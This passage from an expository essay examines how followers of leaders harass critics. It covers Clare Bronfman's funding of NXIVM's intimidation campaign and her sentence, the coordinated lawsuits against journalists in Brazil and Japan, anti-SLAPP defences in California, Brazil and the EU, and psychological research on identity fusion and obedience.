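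On 13 September he emailed Bronfman a draft letter to a woman who had been in DOS, under the subject line "What are your thoughts". The letter was written as if from "the chief attorney of a criminal investigation in Mexico" into more than 20 people. The attorney told the woman that she was connected to investigations of fourteen kinds of wrongdoing, from fraud and stalking to hate crime and corporate espionage. He "strongly" suggested that she withdraw from all past, present and future conversations, news reports and blogs on the subject, and offered to help her, since he represented some of her "victims".

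Less than thirty minutes later, Bronfman emailed the text to an associate in Mexico. The next day the woman received an email from Ricardo Olmedo, a Mexican lawyer, with an attached document that matched Raniere's draft almost word for word.

The Word file's metadata, hidden details stored with the file, listed Bronfman as the user who created it. Metadata alone would be modest evidence, because someone else can use a person's computer or copy an old file. But here it agreed with the emails before and after the file, and it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for all of this evidence.

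Raniere sent Bronfman more drafts. She passed them to Olmedo, who sent them to other women from DOS. In a draft of 18 September, Raniere warned that the investigations would multiply and that "This will not go away."

A letter like this costs almost nothing and needs no judge's approval. The people threatening these women also held their most damaging secrets. One recipient told Garaufis that she took the letter as a warning to keep her mouth shut about DOS "or I would suffer the consequences". Another called it an "underhanded intimidation tactic". The *Times* still published its article on 17 October, with Edmondson's description of her branding.

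A second federal judge has considered the same letters in a civil case. Komitee (2024), in *Memorandum & Order*, noted that the complaint did not allege that the Mexican investigation existed, but he held that the plaintiffs had not made out witness tampering under federal law. That crime requires the offender to have a particular American official proceeding in mind, and the letter was mainly about publicity. Its author had even advised the women to cooperate with investigators. Komitee's finding that the letter did not fit one criminal statute is compatible with Garaufis's finding that it was a threat. Someone who frightens a critic out of talking to a reporter, rather than to a court, may not have committed this offence.

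### Bronfman's defence

Bronfman's lawyers asked for a sentence without prison. Sullivan and Levin (2020), in *Sentencing Memorandum of Clare Bronfman*, argued that her offences were out of character and her actions "never ill-intentioned". On the Mexican letters, they said people had told her that someone was calling people linked to a NXIVM company in Mexico, scaring them and persuading them to leave. They said she worried about employees who depended on the business, so she asked lawyers to help stop what she had heard was a crime under Mexican law. Her lawyers also said she was concerned that someone was misusing NXIVM's client list.

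Garaufis refused to let Bronfman "pawn off the entire chain of events on counsel", because Raniere had written the letter's text and Bronfman had forwarded it to the lawyer, who signed it. A client who explains the facts honestly and follows her lawyer's advice has some defence against an accusation of bad faith, even if the advice turns out to be wrong, but here the text came to the lawyer from his client. As for the client list, Garaufis pointed out that the letter never mentioned one.

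Garaufis treated the surveillance the same way. Bronfman said she had believed Canaprobe's work was legal, partly because Canadian law was different. He doubted her claim but thought it didn't matter, since she had clearly spent the money to learn about Raniere's supposed enemies.

She did win on the most serious point, since Garaufis did not find that she had known of DOS before June 2017 or knowingly funded it. He also did not find that she had helped recruit anyone into DOS. His dates are not quite consistent, because elsewhere in the memorandum he says she received the requests for collateral in September, which would mean she had known of the women's fears for less than two weeks when she forwarded the first letter. The appeals court later used the June date and noted that nobody disputed it.

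Garaufis faulted Bronfman for avoiding finding out. He relied on Salzman's testimony that Bronfman "didn't want to know anything" about DOS that she didn't need to know, and on one of Bronfman's old emails to Herbits about the effort against Ross. In that email, she said she did not want to know who was paying for it or how Herbits stopped it, only that "it just needs to be done, and quickly".

This finding is less well supported than the ones about the letter. The email is from 2008, seven years before DOS existed. Salzman was a cooperating witness, Bronfman's lawyers had no chance to question her at Raniere's trial, and Garaufis himself had cut short her cross-examination by Raniere's lawyer because he feared she would break down. The appeals judges decided that this had not harmed Raniere, since he had declined the prosecution's offer to bring her back, but we still don't know how her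 opinion of Bronfman would have stood up to hostile questions.

Bronfman's conduct after she knew is easier to judge. In December 2017, two months after the *Times* article, she publicly called DOS a "sorority" that had "truly benefited the lives of its members". She also tried to have Edmondson prosecuted in Vancouver. By then she had read the women's requests for their photographs and helped to send the threats, although her lawyers said she had only limited information at the time. She may have sincerely believed that Raniere's accusers were criminals, and Garaufis accepted that her remorse for her own two crimes was genuine.

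### From 27 months to 81

Bronfman pleaded guilty to two crimes. The first concerned an immigrant worker. Bronfman helped her get a visa by stating that she would earn $3,600 a month at a NXIVM fitness company, then barely paid her. When the woman asked to look for other work, Bronfman warned her that it might affect her visa. The second crime concerned Pamela Cafritz, a close associate of Bronfman and Raniere. In the fifteen months after Cafritz died, Bronfman paid about $135,000 in bills charged to Cafritz's credit card.

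Federal judges start with an advisory table that gives a range of months based on the seriousness of the crimes and the defendant's criminal record. Bronfman's two offences scored 12 and 16 for seriousness. Her total was the higher score, plus two points for the second offence and minus two for pleading guilty, which left it at 16. For someone with no criminal history, the range at that score is 21 to 27 months. Garaufis imposed the longer sentence even though he had rejected two proposed increases to the score.

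He then imposed 81 months, three times the top of the range. The law requires a judge to consider the defendant's history and the circumstances of the crime as well as the table, and he thought the table left out most of what mattered. He gave weight to her treatment of immigrant workers, her use of money and status as "a sword" against Raniere's enemies, and her decision to stand by Raniere after she learned about DOS. He didn't say how many months each factor added, so we can't tell how much of the sentence was for harassing critics. He also connected the harassment to the worst crimes in the case, writing that a culture of threatening dissenters was one of the ways Raniere kept power over his victims.

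One objection to this method is that prosecutors never charged Bronfman over Ross, Canaprobe or the letters, yet these helped triple her sentence on a lower standard of proof than a conviction requires. American law allows this. The objection is weaker where Garaufis relied on emails Bronfman wrote herself than where he relied on other people's testimony.

On appeal, Bronfman argued that the judge had wrongly found her wilfully blind to the abuses in DOS, and that her sentence was out of line with other people's. Allison Mack, the actress who had helped to run DOS, later received 36 months, and NXIVM's bookkeeper received probation. Bronfman's lawyers found 27 defendants nationwide who had been convicted of the same two offences, and none had been sentenced above the advisory range.

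The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected all of these arguments on 9 December 2022. The judges read the sentence as a response mainly to what Bronfman did after June 2017, which made the argument about her earlier blindness much less important. They said the law does not require a judge to compare co-defendants, and also that two of the three she named had cooperated with prosecutors. They accepted her statistics into the record but agreed with Garaufis that the context of her crimes set her apart. The order has no force as precedent, so other judges are not bound by it to treat attacks on critics as a reason for a longer sentence.

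Bronfman has since left prison. *Seagram's Heiress In NXIVM Case OK'd For Fiji After Prison* (Brush, 2026) reports an order clearing her to travel to a small resort she owns in Fiji. Raniere, who is serving 120 years, is still trying to overturn his conviction. He argues that the government planted child pornography on a hard drive, but the appeals court found that he had no new evidence for this (Bloomberg Law, *NXIVM Leader Raniere's Sex-Trafficking Convictions Affirmed Anew*, 2025). Even if he were right, that would not affect the emails and invoice connecting Bronfman to the campaign against critics.

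### What a rich follower can do

Garaufis took his figure for Bronfman's gifts, more than $100 million, from her lawyers' memorandum. The plaintiffs in the civil suit say Clare and Sara together gave a similar sum, and CultNews cites an Albany newspaper's report that NXIVM had consumed as much as $150 million of the sisters' fortune. Most of the money was not spent on fighting critics. But the parents of a young woman whom NXIVM sued for putting its course materials online told Garaufis that Clare's support for the case was "the very fuel" of NXIVM's vengeance.

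Money on this scale weakens the usual protections against a SLAPP. Courts discourage hopeless suits by making the loser pay, and Raniere sometimes had to. After he lost patent cases against AT&T and Microsoft, which had nothing to do with critics, a judge ordered him to pay the companies about $1.14 million in legal costs. That would ruin most people, but it was roughly 1% of what Bronfman had given. Garaufis fined Bronfman herself $500,000, the most the law allowed. Together with the $6 million forfeiture in her plea agreement and $96,605 for the immigrant worker, her penalties came to less than 7% of her gifts.

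The courts could restrict Clare Bronfman's freedom more than they could reduce her wealth. Judge Garaufis said he did not know how many other multimillionaires were ready to spend without limit to silence a leader's critics. He hoped instead to deter the more common person who ignores harm done by people close to them.

Bronfman worked on the campaign as well as funding it. She wrote to Herbits in her own words, infected her father's computer herself, and managed NXIVM's legal work. At other times Raniere supplied the idea or the text. Unlike the Guardian's Office, which paid its staff and gave them orders, Raniere had a follower who paid for the work and did some of it herself. He did not need such a department to reach Ross, Edmondson or the women of DOS.

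Her money also paid for his defence. After his arrest she put about $5 million into a fund for her co-defendants' legal fees, and her contributions to a trust for Raniere and the others eventually reached $13.8 million. A friend may pay for a defendant's lawyer, and Garaufis treated the trust as evidence of her loyalty and did not call it misconduct.

The difficulty comes when the same person pays potential witnesses' lawyers. Camila, one of Raniere's victims, alleges that Bronfman arranged and paid for a lawyer who told her not to speak to the FBI. Komitee ruled that this did not amount to witness tampering by Bronfman, partly because Camila had not alleged that Bronfman told the lawyer what to say. A funder can therefore benefit from advice that keeps a witness quiet without leaving evidence that the funder asked for it.

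### Edmondson v. Raniere

Camila and Natalie are plaintiffs in the civil case *Edmondson v. Raniere*, in which seventy former members are seeking damages from Raniere, the Bronfman sisters and others. On 27 September 2024, Komitee decided which of their claims could go forward against the four defendants who had asked him to dismiss the case. He assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true, as the court did when it revived the Cult Awareness Network's suit, so his order does not prove them.

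Komitee dismissed both of Natalie's claims about legal harassment. One was for malicious prosecution, the claim that Allard won against Scientology, and the other was for abuse of process, which means using a court procedure for a purpose it is not meant to serve. In New York, malicious prosecution of this kind requires a criminal case that ended in the victim's favour, but Natalie alleged many complaints to the authorities and no case that followed from them. New York also requires a specific, measurable loss beyond the ordinary burden of defending a lawsuit, and she had not stated one. She had also described what Raniere and the two sisters did as a group without saying who did what.

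Allard could point to an arrest and a dropped charge, but a campaign of complaints that prosecutors ignore and suits that judges dismiss may go on for years without producing anything so definite. The main harm is the time and money the target spends on her defence, which New York law does not count. Komitee permanently dismissed these claims against the Bronfmans because the plaintiffs had already had two chances to improve their complaint.

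The sisters still face racketeering claims, which rest largely on the allegation that NXIVM sold its courses as a fraudulent pyramid scheme, and a claim that they benefited from human trafficking. Only one surviving allegation resembles the campaign against critics. The plaintiffs say that Sara Bronfman offered a man named Adrian a substantial sum to stay in France during Raniere's trial so that he could not testify. Komitee thought this plausibly described witness tampering. Prosecutors never charged her with a crime.

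Komitee found that even the racketeering claims were incomplete, because each plaintiff must show that the sisters' conduct directly injured his or her business or property, and none had yet done so. He gave them 60 days to file a better account of their losses. According to Frank Report's *Allison Mack Out*, the plaintiffs have since agreed to drop Mack, who was never an important financial target, and are concentrating on the Bronfman fortune.

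## Mass lawsuits by believers in Brazil and Japan, and the legal defences

Followers can run a campaign of lawsuits without a patron like Clare Bronfman if enough of them each file a cheap one. Members of the Universal Church of the Kingdom of God, a neo-Pentecostal church in Brazil, sued a newspaper reporter this way in 2007 and 2008, and its pastors sued a writer in 2020. In Japan, members of the religious movement Happy Science began suing a publisher in 1991. The method matters more here than whether either group is high-demand, because any large body of loyal people can copy it.

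### The suits against Elvira Lobato

On 15 December 2007 *Folha de S.Paulo*, Brazil's largest daily newspaper, published Elvira Lobato's article on the business empire the Universal Church had built over thirty years. By 30 January, members had filed more than 35 suits against her and the paper in 16 states and over 30 towns, by *Folha*'s count (*Evangelical Media Empire in Brazil Goes to Court to Intimidate Press*, Brazzil). *More than 50 civil defamation suits filed against daily and reporter* (Committee to Protect Journalists, 2008) reported 54 suits by February. The total eventually reached 111.

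Mafei, Kleim and colleagues (2024), in *Monitor de Assedio Judicial Contra Jornalistas no Brasil*, explain how the claimants kept their own costs down. They used small claims courts, which Brazil set up to help people such as consumers with a complaint against a big company. A claimant pays no court fees at first instance, needs no lawyer for a claim of up to 20 times the minimum wage, and can sue somewhere other than where the defendant lives. The church members all filed in small, remote towns. A defendant had to attend each hearing or send a representative, or risk losing by default, and Lobato had no way to get the suits joined. So the newspaper paid for flights, hotels and representatives all over the country.

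The complaints were also very similar. Taís Gasparian, the newspaper's lawyer, told IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, that the texts were "90 percent the same". The claimants cited the same biblical passages, and all said people had harassed them in the street because of the article. Gasparian was defending the paper, but federal prosecutors later described the complaints similarly.

The suits failed in court. By early 2009 judges had decided 58 of the 105 then on file, all in Lobato's favour, IFEX reported. One problem was that Lobato had written about the church's assets, not about the claimants. A judge in Tarauacá, in the Amazonian state of Acre, rejected a claim because the article had not offended the claimant individually, according to Brazzil's *Brazil's Christian Church Loses First 5 of About 100 Lawsuits Against Press*. Lobato won all 111 suits, according to *Nota Técnica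 PFDC nº 14/2026*, a legal memorandum from Brazil's federal prosecutors (Ministério Público Federal).

Lobato stopped covering the church anyway. She told Abraji, the Brazilian association of investigative journalists that published Mafei and colleagues' report, that she could no longer write impartially about an institution that had persecuted her. She has also said that the strain made her retire sooner. A freelancer would not have had the support of a big newspaper's lawyers, as she did.

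### The suits against J. P. Cuenca

In June 2020 the writer João Paulo Cuenca tweeted that Brazilians would be free only when the last Bolsonaro was hanged with the guts of the last Universal Church pastor. Jair Bolsonaro was then president, and church officials had supported his government. PEN America's *brazilian filmmaker subjected to wave of harassment after satirical tweet* explains that Cuenca was adapting an old line usually attributed to the French priest Jean Meslier. People threatened him online, the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle dropped him as a columnist, and then pastors began to sue him.

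Counts of the suits range from 143 to 145. Prosecutors say there were 144, in 19 states, while Cuenca writes in *The entrails case* that the pastors sued in every state except his own. The pastors sought more than a million reais in total, or about 7,000 each, according to PEN America's *João Paulo Cuenca*. By April 2022 Cuenca had won 91 of 143 suits or had them dismissed, according to Media Defence's *Over 140 Lawsuits Filed against Journalist João Paulo Cuenca in Brazil*; the other 52 were lost or undecided. The pastors had a somewhat better case than Lobato's opponents because Cuenca had written about pastors, though most readers would have recognised that he was joking.

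The church's lawyers denied that the church had coordinated the suits. One claimant, Paulo José Avelino da Silva, a pastor in Maragogi, said he had sued on his own initiative because the tweet made him feel excluded from his own country (*A Brazilian Writer Saw Tweet as Tame*, 2020). Gasparian called both waves of suits copy-paste jobs.

Prosecutors side with Gasparian and say the church mobilised its pastors. In February 2025 they sued the church for at least 5 million reais in collective damages. Agenda do Poder's *The Federal Public Prosecutor's Office's lawsuit regarding the Universal Church* reports that an appeals court has since kept the case in the federal courts, but no judge has yet ruled on whether the church organised anything.

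Somebody must have shared a text, since 144 pastors in 19 states would not independently write the same complaint within a short period. Da Silva may still have been truly offended. The matching complaints also don't show who wrote the text, or whether a superior told the pastors to use it or a colleague merely passed it round. The Church of Scientology's lawyer admitted helping to organise the suits against the Cult Awareness Network, but nobody at the Universal Church has made a similar admission, so the pastors may have sued under orders, voluntarily, or some of each.

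Secular groups can also run campaigns like this. Gun collectors and hunters filed more than 90 suits in various districts against the economist Ricardo Sennes after he went on television and criticized the repeal of army rules on tracing weapons.

Mafei and colleagues found 654 suits against Brazilian journalists between 2008 and 2024 that met their definition of judicial harassment. They attributed 57.4% to the power of organised groups and only 13.7% to economic power. These percentages partly reflect the decision to count each suit in a campaign separately. The researchers also started from notorious cases and from reports sent to Abraji, so their collection is not a representative sample of Brazilian litigation. Still, the suits show that a crowd with little money can file more lawsuits than a billionaire. Luciano Hang, a billionaire retailer and the most prolific single claimant, filed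 53, well under half the number the pastors filed against Cuenca.

### Happy Science in Japan

Ryuho Okawa, a law graduate of the University of Tokyo, founded Happy Science (Kofuku no Kagaku in Japanese) and said he could communicate with figures such as the Buddha. Formal membership required reading at least ten of his books. The group claimed about five million members at the end of 1991, according to Religion in Modern Asia Newsletter's *Kofuku no Kagaku*.

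That year Kodansha, one of Japan's largest publishers, ran critical articles about Okawa in its magazines. Believers, including well-known actresses and writers, demonstrated against the company and flooded it with faxes. A Tokyo court later made Happy Science pay Kodansha for the disruption. Members also sued Kodansha in their own names over the distress the articles caused them. They lost because the articles were about their leader rather than them, which is much the same reason Lobato's opponents lost in Brazil.

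Happy Science also sued people with less money. When former believers went to court to recover about 230 million yen in donations, the group sued them and their lawyers for defamation and demanded 800 million yen. In 2001 the Tokyo District Court ruled that the group's claim against one of the lawyers was abusive and ordered the group to compensate him.

Japanese courts rarely do this. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, suing someone is wrongful only if the claim had no basis and the claimant knew that or could easily have found out. A believer who sincerely thinks the law protects his leader's honour might therefore avoid liability. The remedy also comes late, because the lawyer had to defend himself against a claim for a huge sum before a court recognised it as abusive.

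### How an anti-SLAPP motion works

California's anti-SLAPP law of 1992 lets a defendant try to end such a suit early. The defendant files a motion within 60 days of receiving the complaint, which freezes discovery unless the judge sees good cause to allow some. The judge then applies the same two steps as in Leah Remini's case. First, the defendant must show that the claim arises from free speech or from petitioning the authorities, which includes going to court. The claimant then needs evidence that would support a judgment in his favour if a jury believed it. If he has none, the judge dismisses the claim and the claimant pays the defendant's legal costs.

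In an early example, the Church of Scientology of California sued Larry Wollersheim, a former Scientologist, in February 1993 to overturn a 1986 judgment. That judgment had awarded him damages after church members ruined his photography business. The church's case relied on what the trial judge, Ronald Swearinger, had told a magazine reporter: during the trial, people had followed him, his tyres had been slashed and his collie had drowned in his pool. The church argued that Swearinger had blamed Scientologists for this, that court staff had told the jurors so, and that this had biased everyone against it.

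In *Church of Scientology v. Wollersheim* (1996), the California Court of Appeal applied the two steps. On the first, the church said it was attacking a judgment, not Wollersheim's right to sue. The judges replied that he had obtained the judgment by using the courts, so the statute covered an attack on it. They also considered that Scientology bodies had brought two failed federal actions, one against Wollersheim, his lawyer and his expert witnesses and another against judges in his case, and had kept his 1980 lawsuit going for 15 years. The new suit appeared to be another attempt to punish him and make collecting his money too expensive.

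On the second step, the church had almost no admissible evidence. Its lawyers swore to what a reporter said the judge had said, and to what a juror said court staff had told her, which is double hearsay. The juror had heard about the tyres and the dog only after the trial, and the jury's foreperson swore that no one had mentioned either during it. The church had also complained of bias in 1986 and then waited years to sue. The judges dismissed the suit and upheld an award of $130,506.71 for Wollersheim's legal costs, plus the costs of the appeal.

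Even this success took three years, partly because the trial court paused the case while the California Supreme Court considered the original judgment. Wollersheim said the whole fight, not counting lawyers' fees, had cost him about $300,000 and put him more than $900,000 in debt. The award did not reimburse him for any of these losses.

Chamberlain (2005), in *Nuts and Bolts of Anti SLAPP*, notes that the California Supreme Court disapproved the decision on one point in 2002. In that case, the court held that a defendant need not show that the claimant meant to silence him. This makes the anti-SLAPP motion more useful against believers, whose motives are hard to establish.

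### Brazil's ruling on judicial harassment

Brazil instead addressed the number of suits and the distance between them. In 2021 Abraji and the Brazilian Press Association asked the Supreme Court to stop people from suing a journalist all over the country for one story. After two suspensions, the judges adopted Justice Luís Roberto Barroso's definition of judicial harassment on 22 May 2024, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *The case of judicial harassment against journalists in Brazil* (2024). The definition covers numerous suits over the same facts, filed in different districts, with "the intention or effect" of constraining a journalist or news outlet or making the defence difficult or too expensive.

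A defendant who shows this can ask for all the suits to be moved to one court where she lives. The court also ruled that journalists and news outlets are liable only for deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence, such as an obvious failure to check the facts. Under these rules, Lobato could have answered 111 claims in one place, and most of the claimants would have had to travel.

The words "or effect" matter because they remove the need to prove that a church gave an order. But the decision itself, STF (2024), is worded inconsistently. Its definition covers intention or effect, while the passage on joining the cases refers to suits with the "notorious" aim of harming the defence. If a lower court followed the stricter wording, claimants like da Silva could reply that they had no such aim and were just offended.

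Prosecutors complain that the definition misses other kinds of abuse, such as a single suit for a ruinous sum. Mafei and colleagues describe a case in which Gilmar Mendes, a Supreme Court justice, sued the journalist Rubens Valente over a book and won about 310,000 reais, including costs. Valente paid with the help of an online collection. Mendes was one of five justices who partly dissented from the 2024 ruling.

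### The European Union's directive

EU governments gave final approval to their own anti-SLAPP directive on 19 March 2024. It is often called Daphne's Law, after Daphne Caruana Galizia, a Maltese journalist who was facing dozens of libel suits when a car bomb killed her in 2017. As in California, a court can dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim early, and the claimant must show that the claim has substance. A court can also make the claimant provide security for the defendant's costs, pay those costs in full, and pay a penalty if the suit is abusive. EU courts can also refuse to enforce abusive judgments from outside the Union.

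The directive takes effect through national law, which member states had until 7 May 2026 to pass. It requires them to protect defendants only in civil cases with a cross-border element. A state can therefore comply fully and still not help a reporter when a hundred people in her own country sue her there over a local story. Mafei and colleagues cite a Polish and a Croatian newspaper that had each faced 65 claims. If the claimants and everything else relevant were in the same country as the paper, the directive would not apply.

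### Crowds, fortunes and secret operations

None of these defences works against every kind of campaign. Joining the suits works best against scattered believers because the defendant no longer has to fight in many places. The Californian motion could defeat each suit, but Lobato would have had to file it 111 times. At Keating and colleagues' median of $39,000 for defeating a weak defamation suit, that would have cost about $4.3 million. She would have had a right to recover costs from each pastor, but perhaps little hope of collecting them. The rule on costs might have been more useful as a deterrent, since a pastor of modest means would probably hesitate to sue at the risk of a $39,000 bill.

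But joining cases does little against a rich funder who files one enormous suit, or who sues many critics separately over different articles, as Hang did. It would not have applied to the lawsuits Bronfman supported. An early dismissal would at least shorten such a suit, but an award the size of Wollersheim's would hardly have troubled her.

A well-advised claimant can also bring a claim that does not look like an attack on speech. NXIVM accused a reporter of hacking, and most of the Scientologists who sued the Cult Awareness Network complained that it had refused them membership. A judge could reasonably have decided that such claims did not arise from speech, and an anti-SLAPP motion would then have failed at the first step.

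These laws are almost useless against covert operations. The people who framed Paulette Cooper for bomb threats did not need to sue her, and Raniere's letters to the women of DOS never went before a judge. Victims have to rely on the police or sue, and if they sue, an anti-SLAPP law may be used against them. Scientology has used California's law against Leah Remini, who alleges harassment. In 2014 it also used the law against a man named Woodward, who was suing over his donations. The church argued that everything it had done to persuade him to give was religious speech (California Court of Appeal, 2016).

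### The honest claimant

People with good claims can also lose under these rules. In California, a claimant has to produce evidence before discovery, when the other side may hold most of it. Hammock noted in his ruling on Remini's case that claimants are supposed to get some leeway at this early stage, but a binding precedent seemed to rule out statements containing double hearsay. A person harassed by a secretive organisation may have little other evidence at first. If she loses the motion, she also owes the organisation's legal costs.

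The judges in Wollersheim's case were aware of the danger. His side wanted "probability" of success to mean a better than even chance, but the judges refused because that could interfere with the right to a jury trial. A claimant needs only enough admissible evidence to win if a jury believes it. The judges also pointed out that a claimant with good cause can ask for discovery, and that the church had not asked. These rules protect claimants, although a claimant has to pay a lawyer to use them.

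A group with a history of aggressive lawsuits may still have a valid claim. In April 2025 Happy Science's *Public Relations Division* (2025) announced that Japan's Supreme Court had dismissed an appeal by the publisher Gentosha, leaving the group with what it called a complete victory. The group could not have won that judgment under a rule that barred claims because of who brought them.

Brazil's rules have their own drawbacks. A person whom a journalist falsely accuses through carelessness now gets no compensation unless the carelessness was gross. Barroso had accepted this kind of harm in an earlier case, writing that defending free expression can mean having to live with injustice. Joining the suits also disadvantages any claimant who did act alone. If da Silva was telling the truth, he would have to pursue his complaint in Cuenca's home city because more than a hundred other pastors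 had filed the same one.

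## Surveys and experiments: why people fight for a leader

Court records show that some 144 pastors sued the writer João Paulo Cuenca over a tweet, but not why they sued and their colleagues did not. Psychologists study this question by asking people how attached they feel to a group or leader and what they would do to defend it. Their surveys include people who would do nothing, who seldom appear in court records. But most of the research concerns politics, war, football or celebrities, not high-demand groups, and most of it measures what people say they would do.

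### Identity fusion and how to measure it

The best-developed explanation is identity fusion. *Cognitive Linguistic Identity Fusion Score (CLIFS)* (2025), a paper on detecting fusion in people's writing, describes it as a "visceral feeling of oneness", often with a group. Psychologists developed the theory to explain attacks such as those of September 11, 2001. A fused person feels an attack on the group as an attack on herself, but she keeps a strong sense of who she is, whereas an older theory held that people set their personal identity aside to act for a group.

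*How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations* (Varmann, Kruse and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments that tested this difference. The experimenters reminded people of either their personal identity or their group identity. Either reminder increased support among fused people for extreme action on the group's behalf. Among everyone else, the reminder of personal identity had no significant effect.

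Researchers measure fusion in three ways. In the pictorial version, a person sees pairs of circles, one standing for herself and one for the group, and picks the pair whose overlap best matches how she feels. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) describes a computer version, in which she drags a small circle marked "me" towards a larger one and the program calculates the overlap from 0 to 100. On the verbal scale, she rates how far she agrees with seven statements, such as "My leader is me". The same questionnaire usually then measures her willingness to fight and die, with statements like "I would do anything to protect my country".

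Varmann and colleagues combined 90 studies with 36,880 participants. The average correlation between fusion and extreme attitudes or intentions was about 0.50, or 0.46 after a correction for publication bias. A correlation of 0.50 means that fusion statistically accounts for about a quarter (0.50 squared) of the differences between people in these attitudes or intentions. That is a large effect for social psychology, although it varied greatly from study to study.

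The correlation varied with the measure, from 0.52 for the verbal scale to 0.41 for the pictures and 0.33 for the dragged circle. The verbal scale's correlation may be higher partly because people were asked to agree with one set of strong statements and then with another, but that can't explain the correlations for the pictures or the dragged circle. The correlation was also higher for extreme collective action, such as joining violent protests (0.61), than for hostility to outsiders (0.43), which is closer to what critics of Scientology and NXIVM faced.

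It is less clear that fusion adds much to ordinary identification with a group, which had an average correlation of 0.37. The correlation for fusion was clearly stronger in published studies but no stronger in unpublished ones, which one would expect if researchers had tended to publish results that favoured the theory. When Varmann and colleagues looked only at studies that had measured both, fusion had the stronger correlation, and publication made no significant difference. Several of them had helped to develop the theory, so they deserve some credit for reporting a comparison that was unfavourable to it.

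### Fusion with a leader

In *Fusion with political leaders predicts willingness to persecute immigrants and political opponents*, Kunst, Dovidio and Thomsen (2019) applied the idea to a single person, Donald Trump. They ran seven studies between the 2016 US election and 2019 on Americans' feelings of oneness with him. Republicans who felt more fused with Trump were more willing to persecute Muslims violently, even after the researchers controlled for other known predictors. In the third study, a sense of being unfairly worse off than others increased fusion with Trump, and with it the willingness to challenge election results by force. In the fourth, which followed people over time, earlier fusion predicted later willingness to persecute immigrants.

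The last study is the most relevant to followers of a guru. Kunst and colleagues asked people whether they would personally help protect the US border from a caravan of migrants. Fusion with Trump predicted their willingness even after the researchers controlled for fusion with his followers as a group. So devotion to a leader seems to be more than attachment to the movement around him.

All of these studies measured what people said they were willing to do. The questions were also partly about obedience. Varmann, Kunst and colleagues describe the most fused Republicans as the most willing to persecute minorities and the political opposition "if Trump would advocate for it". Someone who agrees to that is saying they would follow Trump's call, and may never act without one.

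Martel, Moniz and colleagues (2024), in *Identity fusion and support for political authoritarianism*, surveyed 1,498 supporters of Trump or Joe Biden a week before the 2020 election. They surveyed those who stayed in the study twice more, the last time a week after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They asked about six actions against the other side, including "locking up key members of the mainstream media", so they came closer than most researchers to asking about critics.

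Among Trump's supporters, each extra point of fusion with him before the election was associated with 0.17 points more support for these actions in January, on a seven-point scale. A six-point gap in fusion would mean about one point more support. Fusion with Biden had no significant effect. Martel and colleagues had expected this, because Biden had no history of calling for such actions. If they are right, people's devotion to a leader matters less than what that leader has taught them to want.

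They also tested whether fused supporters backed these actions because they saw Democrats as a threat to the American way of life. That belief accounted for only 8% of the effect. A competing attachment seemed to reduce support, since Trump supporters who felt more fused with the United States were less supportive of action against Democrats. But only about 40% of the original participants completed the third survey, and they had been more fused with Trump at the start than those who dropped out. Before the election, the average Trump supporter opposed the actions, scoring 2.42 on a scale where 4 was neutral.

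The newest test has the same pattern of strong correlations and low averages. In *When the target matters*, Feigin, Gómez and colleagues (2026) asked people in Spain and Israel to choose a living leader who was important to them. The correlation between fusion with that leader and willingness to fight and die for them was 0.42 among 258 Spaniards and 0.53 among 280 Israelis. But willingness averaged 0.41 in Spain and 1.01 in Israel on a scale from 0 to 6. Israelis who answered about their country instead averaged 3.56.

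Most people, then, would not fight for a politician. The averages might be higher in a group like NXIVM, but nobody has published a comparable survey of one. Even when the average is low, a single follower can do a critic serious harm. Clare Bronfman's money was enough to pay for NXIVM's campaign, and a survey of a few hundred people could easily miss someone like her.

These later studies replicate the link between fusion with a leader and stated willingness to support or take extreme action, but they are not fully independent of the earlier work. Swann, who led the original work on fusion, was one of Martel's colleagues, and Gómez worked on both the meta-analysis and the newest study.

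### From willingness to conduct

A few studies come closer to measuring what people have actually done. According to *Anti-social behavior and soccer identities*, fused football fans report more incidents of trouble and more willingness to fight and die for other fans. The reports of trouble may include boasting, but they at least describe past behaviour. *Identity fusion can foster intergroup trust and willingness to cooperate* mentions that almost half the frontline fighters in Libya's 2011 revolution felt extremely close to their battalions, closer than to other groups in their lives. The fighting may have caused that closeness, since people who survive danger together often become attached.

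*Extreme overvalued beliefs and identities* examines the writings of people who committed terrorist attacks. It reports that the combination to look for is fusion, a sense that the group's existence is under threat, hostility to outsiders, and a group that condones violence. But an analyst who starts with people already known to be attackers will probably find devotion in their writings.

Fusion alone can't identify a dangerous follower, because it is too common. Many people are fused with their families and never harass anyone, and according to the research on trust and cooperation, fusion can also go with goodwill towards other groups. Of two equally fused Scientologists, one might have responded to Paulette Cooper's book by writing a polite rebuttal and the other by stealing her medical file.

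### Engaged followership

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s are usually cited to explain why people do harm under orders. His volunteers thought they were studying how punishment affects learning, and an experimenter told them to give a person behind a wall increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts. The shocks were not real. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* notes that Milgram ran 24 versions, and that a clear majority, about two-thirds, went to the end in only some of them. He thought obedient people entered an "agentic state", in which they saw themselves as instruments of the experimenter and no longer felt responsible.

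Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think this makes followers too passive. In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, they argue that people do harm when they identify with a cause and believe the harm serves it. They call such people engaged followers. On this reading, Milgram's volunteers continued because they wanted to help science.

Part of their evidence is a mock prison they ran with the BBC. They assigned men at random to be guards or prisoners, and did not tell the guards how to behave. The men did not automatically adopt their roles. The prisoners came to see themselves as a group and overthrew the guards, and everyone then lived under a more equal system. Some men disliked this system and, without orders from anyone, enthusiastically began plotting a new hierarchy much harsher than the first.

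The evidence from Milgram's experiments is weaker. Researchers gave present-day observers descriptions of the versions of his experiment and asked how strongly each would make a volunteer identify with the experimenter. The versions that scored highest had also produced the most obedience. But *Shock Treatment* acknowledges that these ratings were guesses made decades later, because Milgram had not measured identification.

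Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) tested the idea directly in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, using an online task modelled on Milgram's. They told some participants that the research would advance neuroscience and others that it would advance social science, expecting people to care more about the first. In two studies the neuroscience group completed more of the unpleasant trials. A third study did not reproduce the result. These experiments measured conduct, though of a mild kind, and give the theory mixed support. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* favours the theory but does not count its own results as evidence for it.

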